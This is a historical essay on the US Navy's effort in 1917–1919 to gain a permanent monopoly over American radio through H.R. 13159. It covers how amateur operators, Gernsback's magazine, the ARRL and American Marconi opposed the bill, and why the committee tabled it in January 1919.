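The League also needed official goodwill, which made this a bad time to quarrel with the Navy. One of its relay stations, in Houston, was about to lose its licence, and the League asked the authorities to renew it. An official replied that the War Department had stopped all new amateur licences and renewals south of Austin, and that he was disappointed by how amateurs there had behaved. After a visit to Washington, QST's editors warned that if the government had to deal with amateurs it would use "a very heavy hand". By March the League was preparing to relay coded test messages for government departments, hoping to show that amateurs would be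 useful in a war.

Maxim had no obvious reason to protect the companies. QST's February editorial expressed hope that amateur inventions might loosen the "existing patent monopoly" in wireless manufacturing. Some amateurs had a personal stake in commercial radio. Vermilya, for example, whose comic memoirs QST was printing, managed Marconi's station on Cape Cod. But the League existed to relay messages for free, and it could do that whether the Navy or Marconi owned the shore stations.

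The committee took evidence from 11 to 26 January, and the printed record, *Radio communications* (House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries, 1917), fills 447 pages. The committee never sent the bill to the full House. Howeth explains that the break with Germany on 3 February drew officials' attention elsewhere.

### How the Navy bought the stations without a vote

The executive order of April 1917 gave the Navy control of the commercial stations but not ownership, so the Navy would have had to return them when the war powers ended. It therefore bought many of them. It first acquired the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company, a California firm whose arc transmitters sent a continuous wave instead of the fading bursts of a spark set. It then persuaded the Shipping Board that the government needed to buy the radio sets on all seagoing American ships, and bought American Marconi's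 coastal stations as well. The official reason was wartime necessity, but Howeth writes that officials also wanted to get British influence out of American radio and, if possible, to establish a government monopoly.

American Marconi had told Congress in January 1917 that its coastal stations were not for sale, but it later sold them. According to its own testimony, the stations earned little by themselves and existed mainly to support the sets that the company rented to ships. Once the government owned those sets, the stations had lost most of their commercial purpose, which may explain the sale. Griggs had predicted that the Navy would wear the companies down in five years, but with the help of the war it took less than two.

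Congress had not agreed to any of this. At the December 1918 hearings, Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania reminded Daniels that the committee had refused to bring out a bill to buy wireless apparatus. Edmonds said Daniels had then used government money to buy it anyway and had taken over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress".

The Navy owned nearly all the coastal stations by the end of 1918, but this did not give it a monopoly. Once its wartime authority ended, American Marconi could build new coastal stations and start renting sets to ships again. The Navy needed Congress to pass a law to keep competitors out. It would also have needed new legislation to run a full commercial service from the stations it had bought, because the 1912 Act let it serve the public only where companies provided no adequate service.

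### The exemptions of 1918

While the Navy was buying stations, Maxim was trying to keep new legislation from covering amateurs. Amateur radio's own historians credit him with persuading the sponsors of one bill in the spring of 1918 to exempt amateur stations. A second bill that summer, which concerned commercial radio, also exempted amateurs. The League's people at the hearing believed the Navy when it said that it did not want to kill amateur radio.

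These accounts come from the League's side and do not give either bill's number, so it is hard to judge how much Maxim's appeal achieved. The sponsors may have needed little persuading, because every amateur station was closed for the war anyway. They gave up nothing at the time by exempting amateurs, and they removed a possible source of complaint.

The summer bill was separate from a measure that did become law in July 1918. Voteview's *65th Congress > House > Vote 178* records that on 5 July the House voted 222 to 4 to let the President take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system. That resolution covered far more than commercial radio, and the power lasted only for the war. The vote shows how willing congressmen were to hand over communications temporarily. Five months later the Navy asked them to make its control of radio permanent.

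An amateur exemption was also politically useful to the Navy. If amateurs cared mainly about their own stations, the Navy could satisfy them without giving up anything it wanted from the companies, which would then have to fight the bills alone.

### H.R. 13159, the monopoly bill

H.R. 13159 had a mild title, "A bill to further regulate radio communication". The House *Hearings before the Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries* (1919) contains 476 pages of evidence from five days between 12 and 19 December 1918. MDWiki identifies a companion Senate measure as the Poindexter bill.

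For the companies, H.R. 13159 was much harsher than the original H.R. 19350. The earlier bill would have left them in business, but with a subsidised competitor and many restrictions. The new one would have made the Navy's wartime control permanent and put radio under the Secretary of the Navy. Companies still owned some of the stations the Navy was operating, and they could not have expected to run them again. Daniels had asked for nearly this much in December 1916. When he asked again, the Navy already had most of the coastal network, and he praised its foresight in buying the stations.

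The bill was also worse for amateurs. The League believed it would end amateur radio, while MDWiki describes its effect as a severe restriction. In practice the difference may have been small. Amateurs' licences had expired during the war, so they needed new ones to transmit lawfully. If Congress put all radio under the Navy and did not provide for amateur licences, the Navy could keep amateurs off the air by not issuing any. People who only listened had never needed a licence, but a law giving the Navy control over every use of radio might have covered receivers too.

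Maxim had reason to feel misled, since the Navy had said only months earlier that it did not want to kill amateur radio. The Navy may have changed its mind, or its drafters may have been thinking about Marconi and paid little attention to amateurs. The second explanation fits better with the hearings, where Todd, now a captain and still Director of Naval Communications, offered an amendment to help the amateurs. He is unlikely to have done so that quickly if shutting them down had been an important aim.

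Howeth describes Todd's amendment in one sentence, without quoting it. He writes that Todd designed it to appease the amateurs and that "to a large extent" it did. It was therefore another exemption for amateurs, and it left Navy ownership of commercial radio in the bill. His claim that it appeased them needs some caution, because he cites no satisfied amateur and amateurs testified against the bill at the same hearings.

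Even a generous exemption would have left amateurs dependent on the Navy. Before the war they had dealt with the Commerce Department, which encouraged them and had no messages of its own to protect. The Navy wanted airwaves free of interference for its fleet, and during the war it had forbidden even dummy aerials. An amateur who wanted a longer wavelength would have had to ask the Navy, which might want the same wavelength for itself.

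A monopoly would also have changed amateurs' job prospects. Many commercial operators had started as amateurs, and under the bill the shore jobs that amateurs hoped for would have been with the Navy. QST (1917) reported in April that radio operators could join the Navy by enlisting for perhaps three years or by serving in the reserve for at least three weeks a year for four years. Some amateurs would have been happy with those terms, but others would have preferred a job they could leave.

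The bills differed as follows.

| Bill | Commercial stations | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 19350 (January 1917) | Companies could continue under tighter limits, with the Navy as a competitor and a buyer of coastal stations | Could continue under licence, but the President could close stations in peacetime |
| H.R. 19350 with Daniels's proposal | The Navy would buy all of them within two years, except sets on merchant ships | No purchase of amateur stations |
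| Two bills of spring and summer 1918 | The summer bill concerned commercial radio | Exempt in both, according to amateur historians |
| H.R. 13159 (December 1918) | Permanent Navy control | No secure right to operate, and possibly a complete end to amateur radio |
| H.R. 13159 with Todd's amendment | Permanent Navy control | A concession meant to let them continue |

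## How did amateurs fight the bill in the winter of 1918–1919?

The amateurs' leaders organised by post, using their lists of names and addresses. When the hearings on H.R. 13159 opened on 12 December 1918, amateurs had been off the air for twenty months, so they could not relay an appeal from station to station, as Gernsback's League had done with its message to the President in 1916. QST had last appeared in September 1917, and many of the most active operators were still in military service.

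### The League's blue cards

The ARRL's directors had kept meeting during the closure. J. O. Smith, the League's traffic manager, recalled in QST (1919) the many nights they spent at board meetings with "nothing whatever to look forward to". They had no magazine to print a warning in, so they mailed cards, later known as the "Little Blue Cards", to every licensed amateur in the country. The cards described the threat and asked for support. Because so many amateurs were away in the Army or Navy, the League addressed the cards to "any member of the family".

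This wording had other advantages. Many amateurs were too young to vote, but their fathers could. A sailor would also have been in an awkward position if he wrote to Congress against a bill his own department wanted, but his mother could write freely.

Sending a card to each of the 6,089 licensed stations the Navy had closed would have taken only about $60 in postage, at a cent apiece. Even that was a serious expense for the League, which had $33 in its treasury the following spring. Some cards must have gone astray, since the licence records were nearly two years old. In June 1919 QST's resident humorist, who signed himself "The Old Man", asked whether every amateur in the country had moved since 1917.

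Amateurs and their families sent letters and telegrams to Washington. According to DeSoto's history of amateur radio, many came from mothers whose sons had died in the war, asking Congress to save a hobby that their sons would never enjoy again. DeSoto was writing for the League in 1936, and a story like this is easily exaggerated. But some mothers had certainly lost sons who were amateurs. In June 1919 QST printed a note that William Woodcock's mother had sent with a donation in memory of her son, who had died of pneumonia at the Navy's Great Lakes training station.

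### Gernsback's letters

Gernsback had far more money to spend. In the February issue of the Electrical Experimenter (1919), he reported that the magazine's campaign had mailed about 50,000 letters to amateurs. At the three-cent letter rate, the postage would have cost $1,500. Gernsback (1919), in *Amateur Radio Restored*, put the membership of his Radio League of America at 21,309 that June and recalled that the League had notified its members in December. The League could have supplied fewer than half of the addresses, and the rest probably came from the magazine's subscribers and customers of his parts business.

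He had also campaigned against the Roberts bill in 1910, and said he had fought it "single handedly". In a text that his Electro Importing Company published, he claimed to have got some 8,000 amateurs to send letters and telegrams to their congressmen. In 1919 he again claimed nearly all the credit, writing that no other publication, club or organisation had attempted a nationwide campaign, though he acknowledged that several manufacturers had sent out a few thousand letters. He may not have heard about the League's blue cards, or he may not have wanted to mention a rival.

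Gernsback wrote that "thousands" of protests had reached Washington but gave no exact figure. The claim is plausible, since there would have been 5,000 protests if only one in ten people on his mailing list had written. His claim that the protests produced the Navy's amendment in favour of amateurs is harder to believe. The official print of the amendment is dated 11 December, and his magazine came out on the 15th of each month, so his January editorial on the bill appeared too late to affect it. Protests could have arrived in time only if he wrote to his mailing list by the first days of December and people responded at once. The Navy also had another source of advice about amateurs, since a good number of them were working for it in Washington.

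### The amateurs in Todd's office

Lieutenant J. C. Cooper Jr. of the Naval Reserve, who described himself as an ex-amateur radio operator and an "amateur naval officer", drafted the amendment, though Howeth credits it to Captain Todd. The Electrical Experimenter printed Cooper's statement from the 12 December hearing, in which he explained how he had drafted it. A few days before the hearing, the Navy had called the former amateurs on duty in Washington to a meeting in Todd's office, and 25 or 30 came. The Navy then sent a list of questions to these men and to any others it could find. Cooper compiled their written answers into an amendment, which Todd's department approved.

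Cooper told the committee that no group disagreed "more violently among themselves" than amateurs, and that some of them would think him guilty of high treason. He soon returned to civilian life, and in June 1919 QST listed a J. C. Cooper of Jacksonville, Florida, as manager of one of the ARRL's six divisions. This seems likely to be the same man, in which case the officer who wrote the Navy's exemption was close to the League.

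The Navy had therefore consulted amateurs, but only those under its orders, who had spent the war seeing the interference problem from its side. Most of these former amateurs wanted tighter power limits than the ones Cooper eventually wrote. Cooper said he had raised the limits after talking to two regular Navy officers, Todd and Commander Hooper, because a sharp cut would have forced amateurs to rebuild their sets or give them up.

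The text that Gernsback published did not match Cooper's description of it, and the differences mattered to amateurs.

| | Radio Act of 1912 | Amendment as printed, 11 December | Amendment as Cooper described it, 12 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | Up to 200 metres | 150 to 225 metres | Up to 250 metres |
| Power | 1 kilowatt input, or half that within five nautical miles of a naval or military station | 500 watts in the antenna, or 250 within 150 miles of a coast | 1 kilowatt input, which the government could cut to a half within 100 miles of the sea and a quarter within five miles of its receiving stations |
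| Code test for sending | Not set in the Act | Receive 10 words a minute | Send and receive 15 words a minute |
| Listeners | No licence | Licence required, with a fine of up to $600 | Licence for the station but not for its operator |

The power limits differ less than they seem to, because spark sets wasted much of their energy as heat. An amateur might need a kilowatt or more at the transformer to put 500 watts into the antenna.

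Both versions offered amateurs longer wavelengths than they had before the war. The printed version also defined an amateur station in law, which the 1912 Act had not done. It was one that a citizen operated "for the benefit of himself and science" and that did no real commercial business. Gernsback thought the terms on which amateurs would have gained this legal recognition were dangerous.

### "Verboten"

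Gernsback compared the amendment to the victory of Pyrrhus, the ancient king who said that one more such success would ruin him. He printed a cartoon beside his article in the Electrical Experimenter. It shows an American amateur station in 1919, after the amendment has become law, with a Navy Department notice forbidding the owner to operate between four in the afternoon and eight in the morning. The caption explains that this is not Prussia, where everything is "Verboten". According to MDWiki, a figure in Prussian uniform represents Alexander, and Gernsback had called his January editorial "Prussianizing the American Ether". (MDWiki describes Alexander as Secretary of Commerce, but he was still a congressman and chairman of the committee hearing the bill. He did not join the cabinet until December 1919.)

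The cartoon mocked the amendment's thirteenth paragraph, which would have let the government suspend amateur transmissions "for definite periods of the night or day" wherever it found this necessary. The paragraph ruled out a permanent suspension, but Gernsback replied that an officious operator could ban sending every evening. His fear was reasonable, because schoolboys and men with jobs could operate only in the evening, and signals at these wavelengths travelled much farther after dark. The Navy could have ended long-distance relaying by banning evening transmissions, while still claiming that amateurs were free to send all day.

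He objected just as strongly to licences for people who only listened. Thousands of jewellers, he wrote, kept receivers to set their clocks by the time signals from the Navy's Arlington station. Few of them would bother to get a licence, and many young men would give up the hobby rather than apply for one. Licensing would not keep messages secret either, he argued, because anyone could listen illegally, important messages were in code, and the 1912 Act already punished people who revealed what they heard. These are good arguments, since a receiver causes no interference and the Navy had found during the war that secret listeners were hard to catch.

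As an alternative, he suggested that if Washington wanted to know who owned receivers, Congress could make every seller of radio apparatus hand over its customers' names, as sellers had already done for the Navy during the war. He thought this would give the government the same information "without discouraging thousands of amateurs". It would also have spared his own customers some paperwork. The proposal was odd for a champion of liberty, because listeners would still have been on a government list, and some might not have known it.

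The amendment would also have banned transmitters with spark coils running on direct current, the cheapest kind. Gernsback pointed out that most spark coils used less than 30 or 40 watts, while no transformer on the market used less than 100. He argued that a rule meant to reduce interference would push beginners towards more powerful sets. He was partly right, though coil sets also tended to spread their signals over the widest range of wavelengths. He also claimed that a competent government operator could tune out a spark coil a block away, which, if true, would mean the Navy's complaints over the previous twelve years were unfounded.

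Gernsback accepted more of the amendment than his cartoon suggested. He was happy to ban boys under 15 from transmitting, because they had "made most of the trouble". He did not mind the government revoking the licences of persistent offenders or deputising amateurs to enforce the rules, as QST had suggested in 1917. By February, he was confident that even the amended bill had little chance of passing.

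### Who opposed the monopoly itself?

The companies fought the bill because it would have ended their business, but amateurs did not all object to the same thing. The League's board sent Maxim to testify, and several clubs also sent witnesses. The League objected only to the part of the bill that would have eliminated amateurs, and did not contest Navy ownership of radio. This fit its earlier conduct, since Maxim had probably backed the 1917 bill and had spent 1918 asking for exemptions.

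The Radio Club of America was a New York group that included some of the most technically advanced amateurs. *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, a newspaper report from Washington dated 19 December 1918, lists the club among the opponents of the bill who appeared that day, along with companies and equipment manufacturers. Its spokesman was Paul Godley, a radio engineer from Montclair, New Jersey. Many amateurs had kept his articles on receivers from old copies of QST. Godley asked the committee, if it decided to pass the bill anyway, to license amateurs for both sending and receiving and to let them put their stations anywhere except within five miles of a naval station.

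Godley's proposal was in one way stricter than the existing law. Since 1912, amateurs within five nautical miles of a naval station had been allowed to transmit with up to half a kilowatt, and he offered to ban them from transmitting at all. A five-mile circle around the Brooklyn Navy Yard would have covered about half of Manhattan and much of Brooklyn. In return, he wanted to avoid the much larger coastal zones in the Navy's amendment, which covered most of the big eastern cities. This was a good trade for the country as a whole but would have been a bad one for many amateurs in New York.

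Gernsback's position was between the League's and the club's. He opposed H.R. 13159 with or without the amendment, calling it too autocratic. But he wrote that if Congress had to change the law, he would support the rival Padgett bill, because it gave amateurs exactly the privileges they had before the war, which was "just what the amateurs want". He judged the bills mainly by their effect on amateurs. He also attacked another magazine for not knowing that the Padgett bill existed.

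Not every private experimenter opposed government ownership. Frederick Phelan, a student of electrophysics who, like Godley, came from Montclair, was the only witness to support the bill on 19 December. He thought government ownership would stimulate invention and treat inventors more fairly. His second point had some merit, because a few companies then controlled the important patents, and QST itself had complained about them in 1917.

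### The amateurs' arguments and the Navy's replies

The amateurs' main argument was their war service. They had supplied trained operators at short notice in 1917, and they argued that Congress should keep the hobby alive because another war might come with as little warning. Gernsback also appealed to gratitude, writing that Congress would surely not repay the amateurs by blotting them out.

The Navy did not dispute the amateurs' war record. Cooper told the committee that the former amateurs under his command had been the easiest to train and the most adaptable to new apparatus. He had just put two of them on the President's ship to receive official messages from Washington. But he thought the amateur's "real function" was to prepare himself as an operator for a national emergency, and that the government could set conditions that served this purpose. The amateurs' war service was a strong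 enough argument to save the hobby, but it did not entitle them to run it as they liked. The argument was also weaker than in 1917 because the Navy now had its own schools.

The disagreement over training was about how much skill an amateur should need before he could transmit. Cooper wanted 15 words a minute, sending and receiving, partly to stop beginners from blundering into other people's messages and partly to give them a reason to practise. Representative Saunders, a committee member, worried that this would shut out a boy in "the wilds of my district" with no school nearby. Cooper explained that the boy could learn to receive by listening to real stations and to send with a key and a buzzer. Gernsback, looking at the printed version, could not see why an operator needed to receive at all and wondered if the drafters had meant "send". The Navy was right to require receiving, because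 an amateur who could not read code would not understand a ship's request to stop.

Amateurs also argued that their experiments advanced radio. Cooper half accepted this, saying that the hobby might "possibly" train a man to develop radio further. Recent work on vacuum tubes gave the argument mixed support. Before the war amateurs had made good use of the tubes, which could detect and amplify signals far better than a crystal, but the tubes were fragile and no two behaved alike. In June 1919 QST called the work on these tubes one of the foremost wartime developments in radio. The armed forces needed tens of thousands of tubes that would work reliably in rough conditions. Researchers found that gas trapped in the metal and glass was spoiling the vacuum, and learned to drive it out by heating the tubes and bombarding them with a high-voltage discharge. They also coated the filaments with an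 oxide to make them give off more electrons at a dull glow.

All this happened while American amateurs were forbidden to experiment, so radio could clearly improve without them, at least for a time and with wartime funding. But this does not show that a Navy monopoly would have been good for invention in peacetime. Private manufacturers had made many of the tubes, improving devices that private inventors had created. The amateurs' claim was strongest for cheap experiments that nobody had ordered, and neither side could estimate their value in advance.

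The deepest disagreement was about liberty. Gernsback wrote that the most democratic country in the world would not take away the liberties of "hundreds of thousands of loyal citizens" who had proved their worth. He thought an amateur was entitled to use the air unless the government gave a good reason to stop him, and he said it had not. Cooper, by contrast, told the committee that the ether was a means of communication that had to serve the whole community, and that an amateur had "no place in the scheme of things if he is not useful".

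Cooper's view was the better one for transmitting, because one person's transmission could block another's distress call. Gernsback more or less admitted this in June, once the danger had passed, when he wrote that amateurs had sworn on the air, hogged it and annoyed commercial and government operators, and that it was "not surprising" that the government had tried to curb them. But Cooper's reasoning did not apply to receiving. Listeners did not interfere with anyone, so they should not have had to prove that they were useful.

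### What the amendment did to the Navy's own case

The Navy had always argued that radio needed a single owner because of interference. Saunders saw that the amendment weakened this argument. He asked Cooper whether amateurs who kept to their licences would interfere with stations run by the government or private companies. Cooper replied that he had designed the limits on power and wavelength to prevent this. Saunders then asked whether the committee could ignore any danger from amateurs when it considered government ownership. Cooper thought so, provided that the government inspected amateur stations properly.

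The Navy's own witness had thus agreed that rules could control thousands of stations the government did not own. If rules could keep schoolboys from interfering, perhaps they could do the same for companies. The comparison had limits, because the law could confine amateurs to low power and to wavelengths few others wanted, while companies had to reach ships hundreds of miles away on wavelengths the ships also used to talk to the Navy. Still, the committee now had a reason to ask whether licensing had failed.

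Cooper warned that Congress might later have to move amateurs back to their old limit, because aircraft were starting to use wavelengths close to 250 metres and the fleet was using some below 150. Saunders asked whether this had anything to do with government ownership, and Cooper could say only that the government would probably be running the stations that communicated with aircraft.

Saunders also saw how the amendment would affect the politics of the bill. He suggested to Cooper that amateurs no longer mattered to the decision about ownership, because they would operate outside the field the bill was meant to control. Cooper replied, "That is the idea of the amendment."

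## Did the amateurs defeat the monopoly bill?

On 16 January 1919 the House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries voted unanimously to table H.R. 13159, setting it aside without sending it to the full House. Howeth records that the committee never reconsidered the bill. The vote came four weeks after the hearings ended because the members had put off their decision until after the Christmas recess, according to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*.

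The unanimity is the hardest part to explain. A newspaper report of 25 November 1918, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, called this an administration bill, and the historian Susan Douglas writes in *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987) that President Wilson and Daniels both endorsed it. Both men were Democrats, as was Alexander, the committee's chairman. Republican members had partisan reasons to defeat the bill, but the Democrats were rejecting their own president's position, and Alexander apparently accepted the defeat of his own bill.

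### The case for the amateurs

DeSoto, in the League's 1936 history, called the defeat extraordinary. Supporters of amateur radio had beaten a bill with powerful backing at a time when nobody was on the air and the hobby hardly existed. In 1912, when thousands of amateurs were transmitting, Congress had passed a law that severely restricted them. DeSoto thought the difference was that by 1918 amateurs had a strong national organisation.

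This comparison is weaker than it looks. Congress had to pass some radio law in 1912 to carry out a treaty, but nothing forced it to act in 1919. Amateurs had also helped stop the Roberts plan in 1910, four years before the League existed. And H.R. 19350 died in 1917 even though the League's president had probably backed it. Bills to extend government control of radio tended to fail whether or not the League opposed them.

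Still, the letters probably had some effect. Gernsback claimed that thousands of them reached Washington, and Douglas lends this some support, writing that amateurs "deluged" congressmen with mail. She also found that popular magazines ignored the bill in 1918. Gernsback claimed that many newspapers had attacked it, but if the wider public had barely heard of it, amateurs and their families may have written a large share of the mail Congress received about it. The Christmas delay gave them four more weeks to write. Saunders, a Virginia Democrat, had spoken up for country boys at the hearing, so at least one member of the President's party had amateurs in mind.

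Readers could not have seen Gernsback's "Verboten" cartoon until the February issue came out on 15 January, the day before the committee voted. A retrospective on his career, reproduced by Tesla Universe, nevertheless credits the cartoon with killing the bill.

The Navy's amendment is a bigger problem for DeSoto's explanation. From 12 December the committee had the Navy's offer to let amateurs keep operating, which was all the League had asked for. If protests from amateurs had been the main obstacle, the members could have added the exemption and sent the bill to the House. They killed the bill instead, so they must have had objections that the exemption did not meet.

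Howeth and Gernsback disagree about how well the exemption satisfied amateurs. But the text Gernsback printed has a Senate heading, describes itself as an amendment that a Mr. Watson intended to propose, and does not mention Todd. It may have been a separate proposal, which would explain why its terms were harsher than the ones Cooper described to the House committee. In that case, Gernsback's complaints are weak evidence of how amateurs felt about Todd's version. Most League members would probably have accepted it.

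### The stations Daniels had already bought

When Daniels arrived to testify on 12 December, he met what Douglas calls "an atmosphere of antagonism". A Washington dispatch of 5 December, summarised in the Electrical Experimenter, had revealed his largest purchase for the Navy, 45 of American Marconi's coastal stations and the company's sets on some 300 ships. According to Douglas, the Navy had paid Marconi $1.4 million for its low-power stations. In May the Navy had bought the Federal Telegraph Company to keep it away from Marconi, which had offered $1.6 million. Daniels took the money from the Navy's general appropriations.

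Douglas writes that in 1917 the committee had declined to report a bill to fund such purchases because the Navy controlled the stations for the duration of the war and had no need to own them. Edmonds therefore had a strong case when he rebuked Daniels for going ahead without the consent of Congress. According to Howeth, Edmonds also accused Daniels of forcing a radio monopoly on the government. Representative Greene of Massachusetts joined in, and the New York Times reported that both men thought Daniels had exceeded his authority.

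Howeth says Daniels believed that possession is nine-tenths of the law. He seems to have expected Congress to accept a monopoly that was nearly complete. Instead, he had given the committee a grievance of its own, and Douglas thinks his failure to see this "doomed an already difficult case".

Members of Congress were still angry after the bill failed. After the vote, Frederick Rowe of New York, a committee member, wanted the House to have the Attorney General force the Navy to sell the stations back to the companies. About two weeks later James Mann, the Republican leader in the House, said that Daniels had broken the law and "ought to be impeached". A week after that, Congress amended the naval appropriations bill to stop Daniels from spending any of the money on radio systems. The amendment's sponsor said the purchases had "brought down a storm upon the department".

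Edmonds, Greene, Rowe and Mann were all Republicans and presumably did not mind embarrassing a Democratic secretary. But members of both parties tend to resent an official who spends money on something they have refused to fund. The purchases are therefore a plausible reason for the committee's Democrats to abandon the bill. The amateurs had no part in this objection, and exempting them from the bill would not have resolved it.

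### American Marconi and the "National Wireless Association"

Howeth says American Marconi led the opposition. The company had sold its coastal stations but kept four pairs of high-power stations, one station in each pair for sending and one for receiving, built to exchange messages with England, Scandinavia, Hawaii and Japan. According to the Electrical Experimenter, a company official told reporters that ship-to-shore work had never been a big business and that transatlantic messages would be the best part of the trade. Under H.R. 13159 the Navy would have bought these stations too, so the bill threatened the part of the business that the company most wanted to keep.

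Daniels had argued that no private radio company had ever made an adequate return except by selling stock, because radio could be profitable only as a monopoly. Nally and Griggs answered him before the committee on 17 December. Douglas reports that they released figures showing the company's profits from 1914 to 1917. They also said that its 23,000 stockholders had received only two dividends in sixteen years, and asked whether Congress would now approve confiscation "when success was in sight". The appeal may have won some sympathy, but the dividend record largely fit Daniels's claim that private radio companies earned poor returns.

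They did better when they warned that the Navy, if it ran all wireless, could permanently censor commercial and newspaper messages. The warning was timely because the government's wartime censorship, especially under Postmaster General Albert Burleson, had become increasingly unpopular. Griggs told the press that he doubted the bill would get out of committee.

Howeth writes that the company had help from a "National Wireless Association which had organized powerful support". He does not explain what this body was or cite a source, but he almost certainly meant the National Amateur Wireless Association, which company men ran from the start. When The Wireless Age (1915) announced the association, it named the magazine's editor, J. Andrew White of American Marconi, as administrative officer and White's associate Clayton E. Clayton as managing secretary. Howeth relied on The Wireless Age for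 much of his account of these bills and could easily have dropped a word from the name.

If so, Howeth's explanation and DeSoto's overlap, because some of the support Howeth credits to Marconi would have come from amateurs protesting through the company's own association. This also complicates Howeth's view that Todd's amendment appeased the amateurs. The exemption the Navy offered amateurs did nothing for Marconi, so an association run by the company's staff had good reason to keep its members writing.

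American Marconi did not benefit for long. In February 1919 it resumed talks with General Electric about buying alternators, large machines that generated a continuous wave powerful enough to cross the Atlantic. By then, most Navy officials had given up on government ownership and wanted a strong American-controlled company instead. One of them was Rear Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, whom Daniels had recalled to run naval communications. According to Howeth, Bullard told Daniels that he disagreed with a government monopoly and would rather take another post than support one. In April, Bullard and Hooper persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the talks.

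Without the alternators, and with the Navy determined to end British control, American Marconi had poor prospects. In September its British parent sold its shares to General Electric. On 20 November the new Radio Corporation of America (RCA) took over the business and its staff, with Nally as president. The company that had led the fight against Navy ownership had stopped operating independently ten months after the committee's vote. The stations stayed in private hands, but the Navy had helped choose their new owner.

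### How people felt about government control

By the time of the hearings, Americans had seen the government run other industries. It had taken over the telephone system in July 1918, and supporters of nationalisation had expected lower charges. Instead, as Douglas describes, long-distance rates rose by 20 per cent, and new subscribers had to pay a connection charge that local regulators had repeatedly rejected. The Bell companies' operations still lost more than $13 million under government control, and the Treasury covered $9 million of it. William McAdoo, the Treasury Secretary, gave railway workers a large pay rise and paid for it by raising rates steeply. Even some progressives who had hoped for public ownership were disillusioned.

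Douglas thinks Daniels misjudged Congress and the public. He was proud of how the Navy had run radio, and she agrees he had reason to be. But Congress and the public were thinking about government control of private industry in general, and they did not make an exception for radio, the one service that had gone well.

Her explanation covers Democrats as well as Republicans, since voters of both parties paid telephone bills. It is also consistent with the July 1918 vote, when the House voted overwhelmingly to take over the wires, because that power was only for the war. The Congressional Record (1919) for February does list petitions from citizens of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in favour of national ownership of the railways, but Navy radio does not seem to have had a comparable following. Phelan was its only supporter on the last day of the December hearings.

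The reaction continued into the summer. On 29 May the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce heard evidence on ending wartime control of the wires (*Relinquishment of government control of telephone and telegraph lines*, 1919), and in July Congress returned them to their owners. That month Daniels again asked for a Navy monopoly, this time over ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio. The New York Times objected to the government laying its "bungling and paralyzing hand" on private business.

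Congress did not act on Daniels's request for a monopoly, but it eventually granted a smaller request he had made a few days earlier. Howeth writes that in June 1920 it allowed naval stations to carry commercial messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service.

When Congress refused the monopoly a second time, the amateurs were mostly concerned with something else. That summer the League was trying to get its members back on the air and to make sure that any new law mentioned them. It was not asking Congress to keep the Navy out of commercial radio. This suggests that Congress did not need a mass of letters from amateurs to turn down the monopoly. The comparison with the first refusal is imperfect, because by July 1919 there was a new Congress.

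### Could the 1918 elections have decided it?

In November 1918 the Democrats lost both houses of Congress. Howeth writes that the Republicans, who favoured private industry, were then in control and that government ownership had become "little short of utopian".

His dates are wrong, because the new Congress did not take office until March 1919. The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918) places the December hearings in the third session of the 65th Congress, which was still sitting in mid-February. The committee that tabled the bill in January therefore still had its old members and its Democratic chairman. Republican control can help explain why Daniels failed in July, but not why he failed in January.

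The elections could still have mattered indirectly. After 16 January, Alexander had less than seven weeks to get the bill through the House and the Senate before the old Congress expired. Republicans had good reason to delay, since unfinished bills would lapse and they would soon control Congress. Alexander may have decided that the bill was hopeless and that fighting for it would waste the little time the Democrats had left. Democrats might also have been reluctant to defend wartime controls after their party's defeat.

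This would explain the unanimous vote, because members give up little by tabling a bill that cannot pass. But it is a guess, since neither Howeth nor Douglas quotes a committee member giving this reason. The Navy's difficulties also began before the elections. The same committee had refused to approve the purchase of stations in 1917, when the Democrats were in no immediate danger of losing Congress.

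### What happened to amateurs in other countries

Amateurs survived in countries where the state owned or controlled radio, so their survival did not depend on defeating state ownership. The Electrical Experimenter pointed out in February 1919 that the governments of Britain, France, Germany and Italy already ran their countries' coastal stations, and it presented the Navy's purchase of Marconi's stations as the United States catching up.

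Canada is the strongest evidence against the idea that naval control meant the end of amateur radio. Its radio law put licensing under the Minister of the Naval Service, yet Canadian amateurs could transmit again from 1 May 1919. American amateurs, who had supposedly saved their hobby from the Navy, had to wait five months longer, until 1 October (United States Early Radio History).

The Canadian rules were stricter, though. An amateur could use no more than half a kilowatt, and his wavelength depended on his distance from the nearest government station. Within five miles he had to stay at 50 metres, within 25 miles at 100, and within 75 miles at 150. With the equipment of 1919, an amateur limited to 50 metres because he lived near a station would have found it very hard to reach anyone far away.

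In Britain the Post Office controlled wireless, and nobody could legally send or receive without a licence from the Postmaster General. But the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 let private experimenters get a licence if they showed that they wanted it only for experiments. The war interrupted this arrangement but did not end it. In April 1919 an MP asked when amateurs could resume, and the Postmaster General replied that the departments concerned were considering the question and that he hoped for a decision "very shortly" (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1919). British amateurs were transmitting again by the early 1920s, usually with no more than ten watts, a hundredth of the American limit.

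Australia came closest to what Daniels wanted. Its government closed amateur stations in 1914, put wireless under the navy in 1915 and returned it to civilian control in 1920. Australian amateurs got their transmitting licences back only in the early 1920s, well after the Canadians and Americans. That fits the fear that a navy in charge of radio would be slow to let amateurs return, but the evidence is weak because Britain was also slow, and its navy did not license amateurs.

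In all three countries, amateurs returned to the air under governments that had far more control over radio than the American government did after 1920. They needed a legal way to get a licence and an official willing to grant one. State control affected how long they waited and what they could do once back, especially how much power they could use. H.R. 13159 with Todd's amendment would have left American amateurs in roughly the same position. They would probably have kept their hobby, but the Navy would have set its limits.

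Under the original bill, the amateurs might have waited as long as the Australians to get back on the air. But the Navy would probably have let them return eventually, because it would want trained operators again in another war.

### How much credit the amateurs deserve

The amateurs probably did cause the Navy to offer an exemption. Former amateurs in uniform wrote it, and the Navy listened to them because they and thousands of other amateurs had been useful in the war. Most of the letters probably came too late to affect the exemption. The exemption never took effect because the bill never passed, but it shows that by December 1918 even the Navy preferred accommodating amateurs to fighting them.

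The amateurs also helped to get the bill tabled. Families in many districts wrote letters about a measure that few other voters had noticed, which must have made it easier for Democrats on the committee to vote against the administration. They may have turned a divided vote into a unanimous one. Without a count of the letters, or a member's own explanation of his vote, nobody can say how much difference they made.

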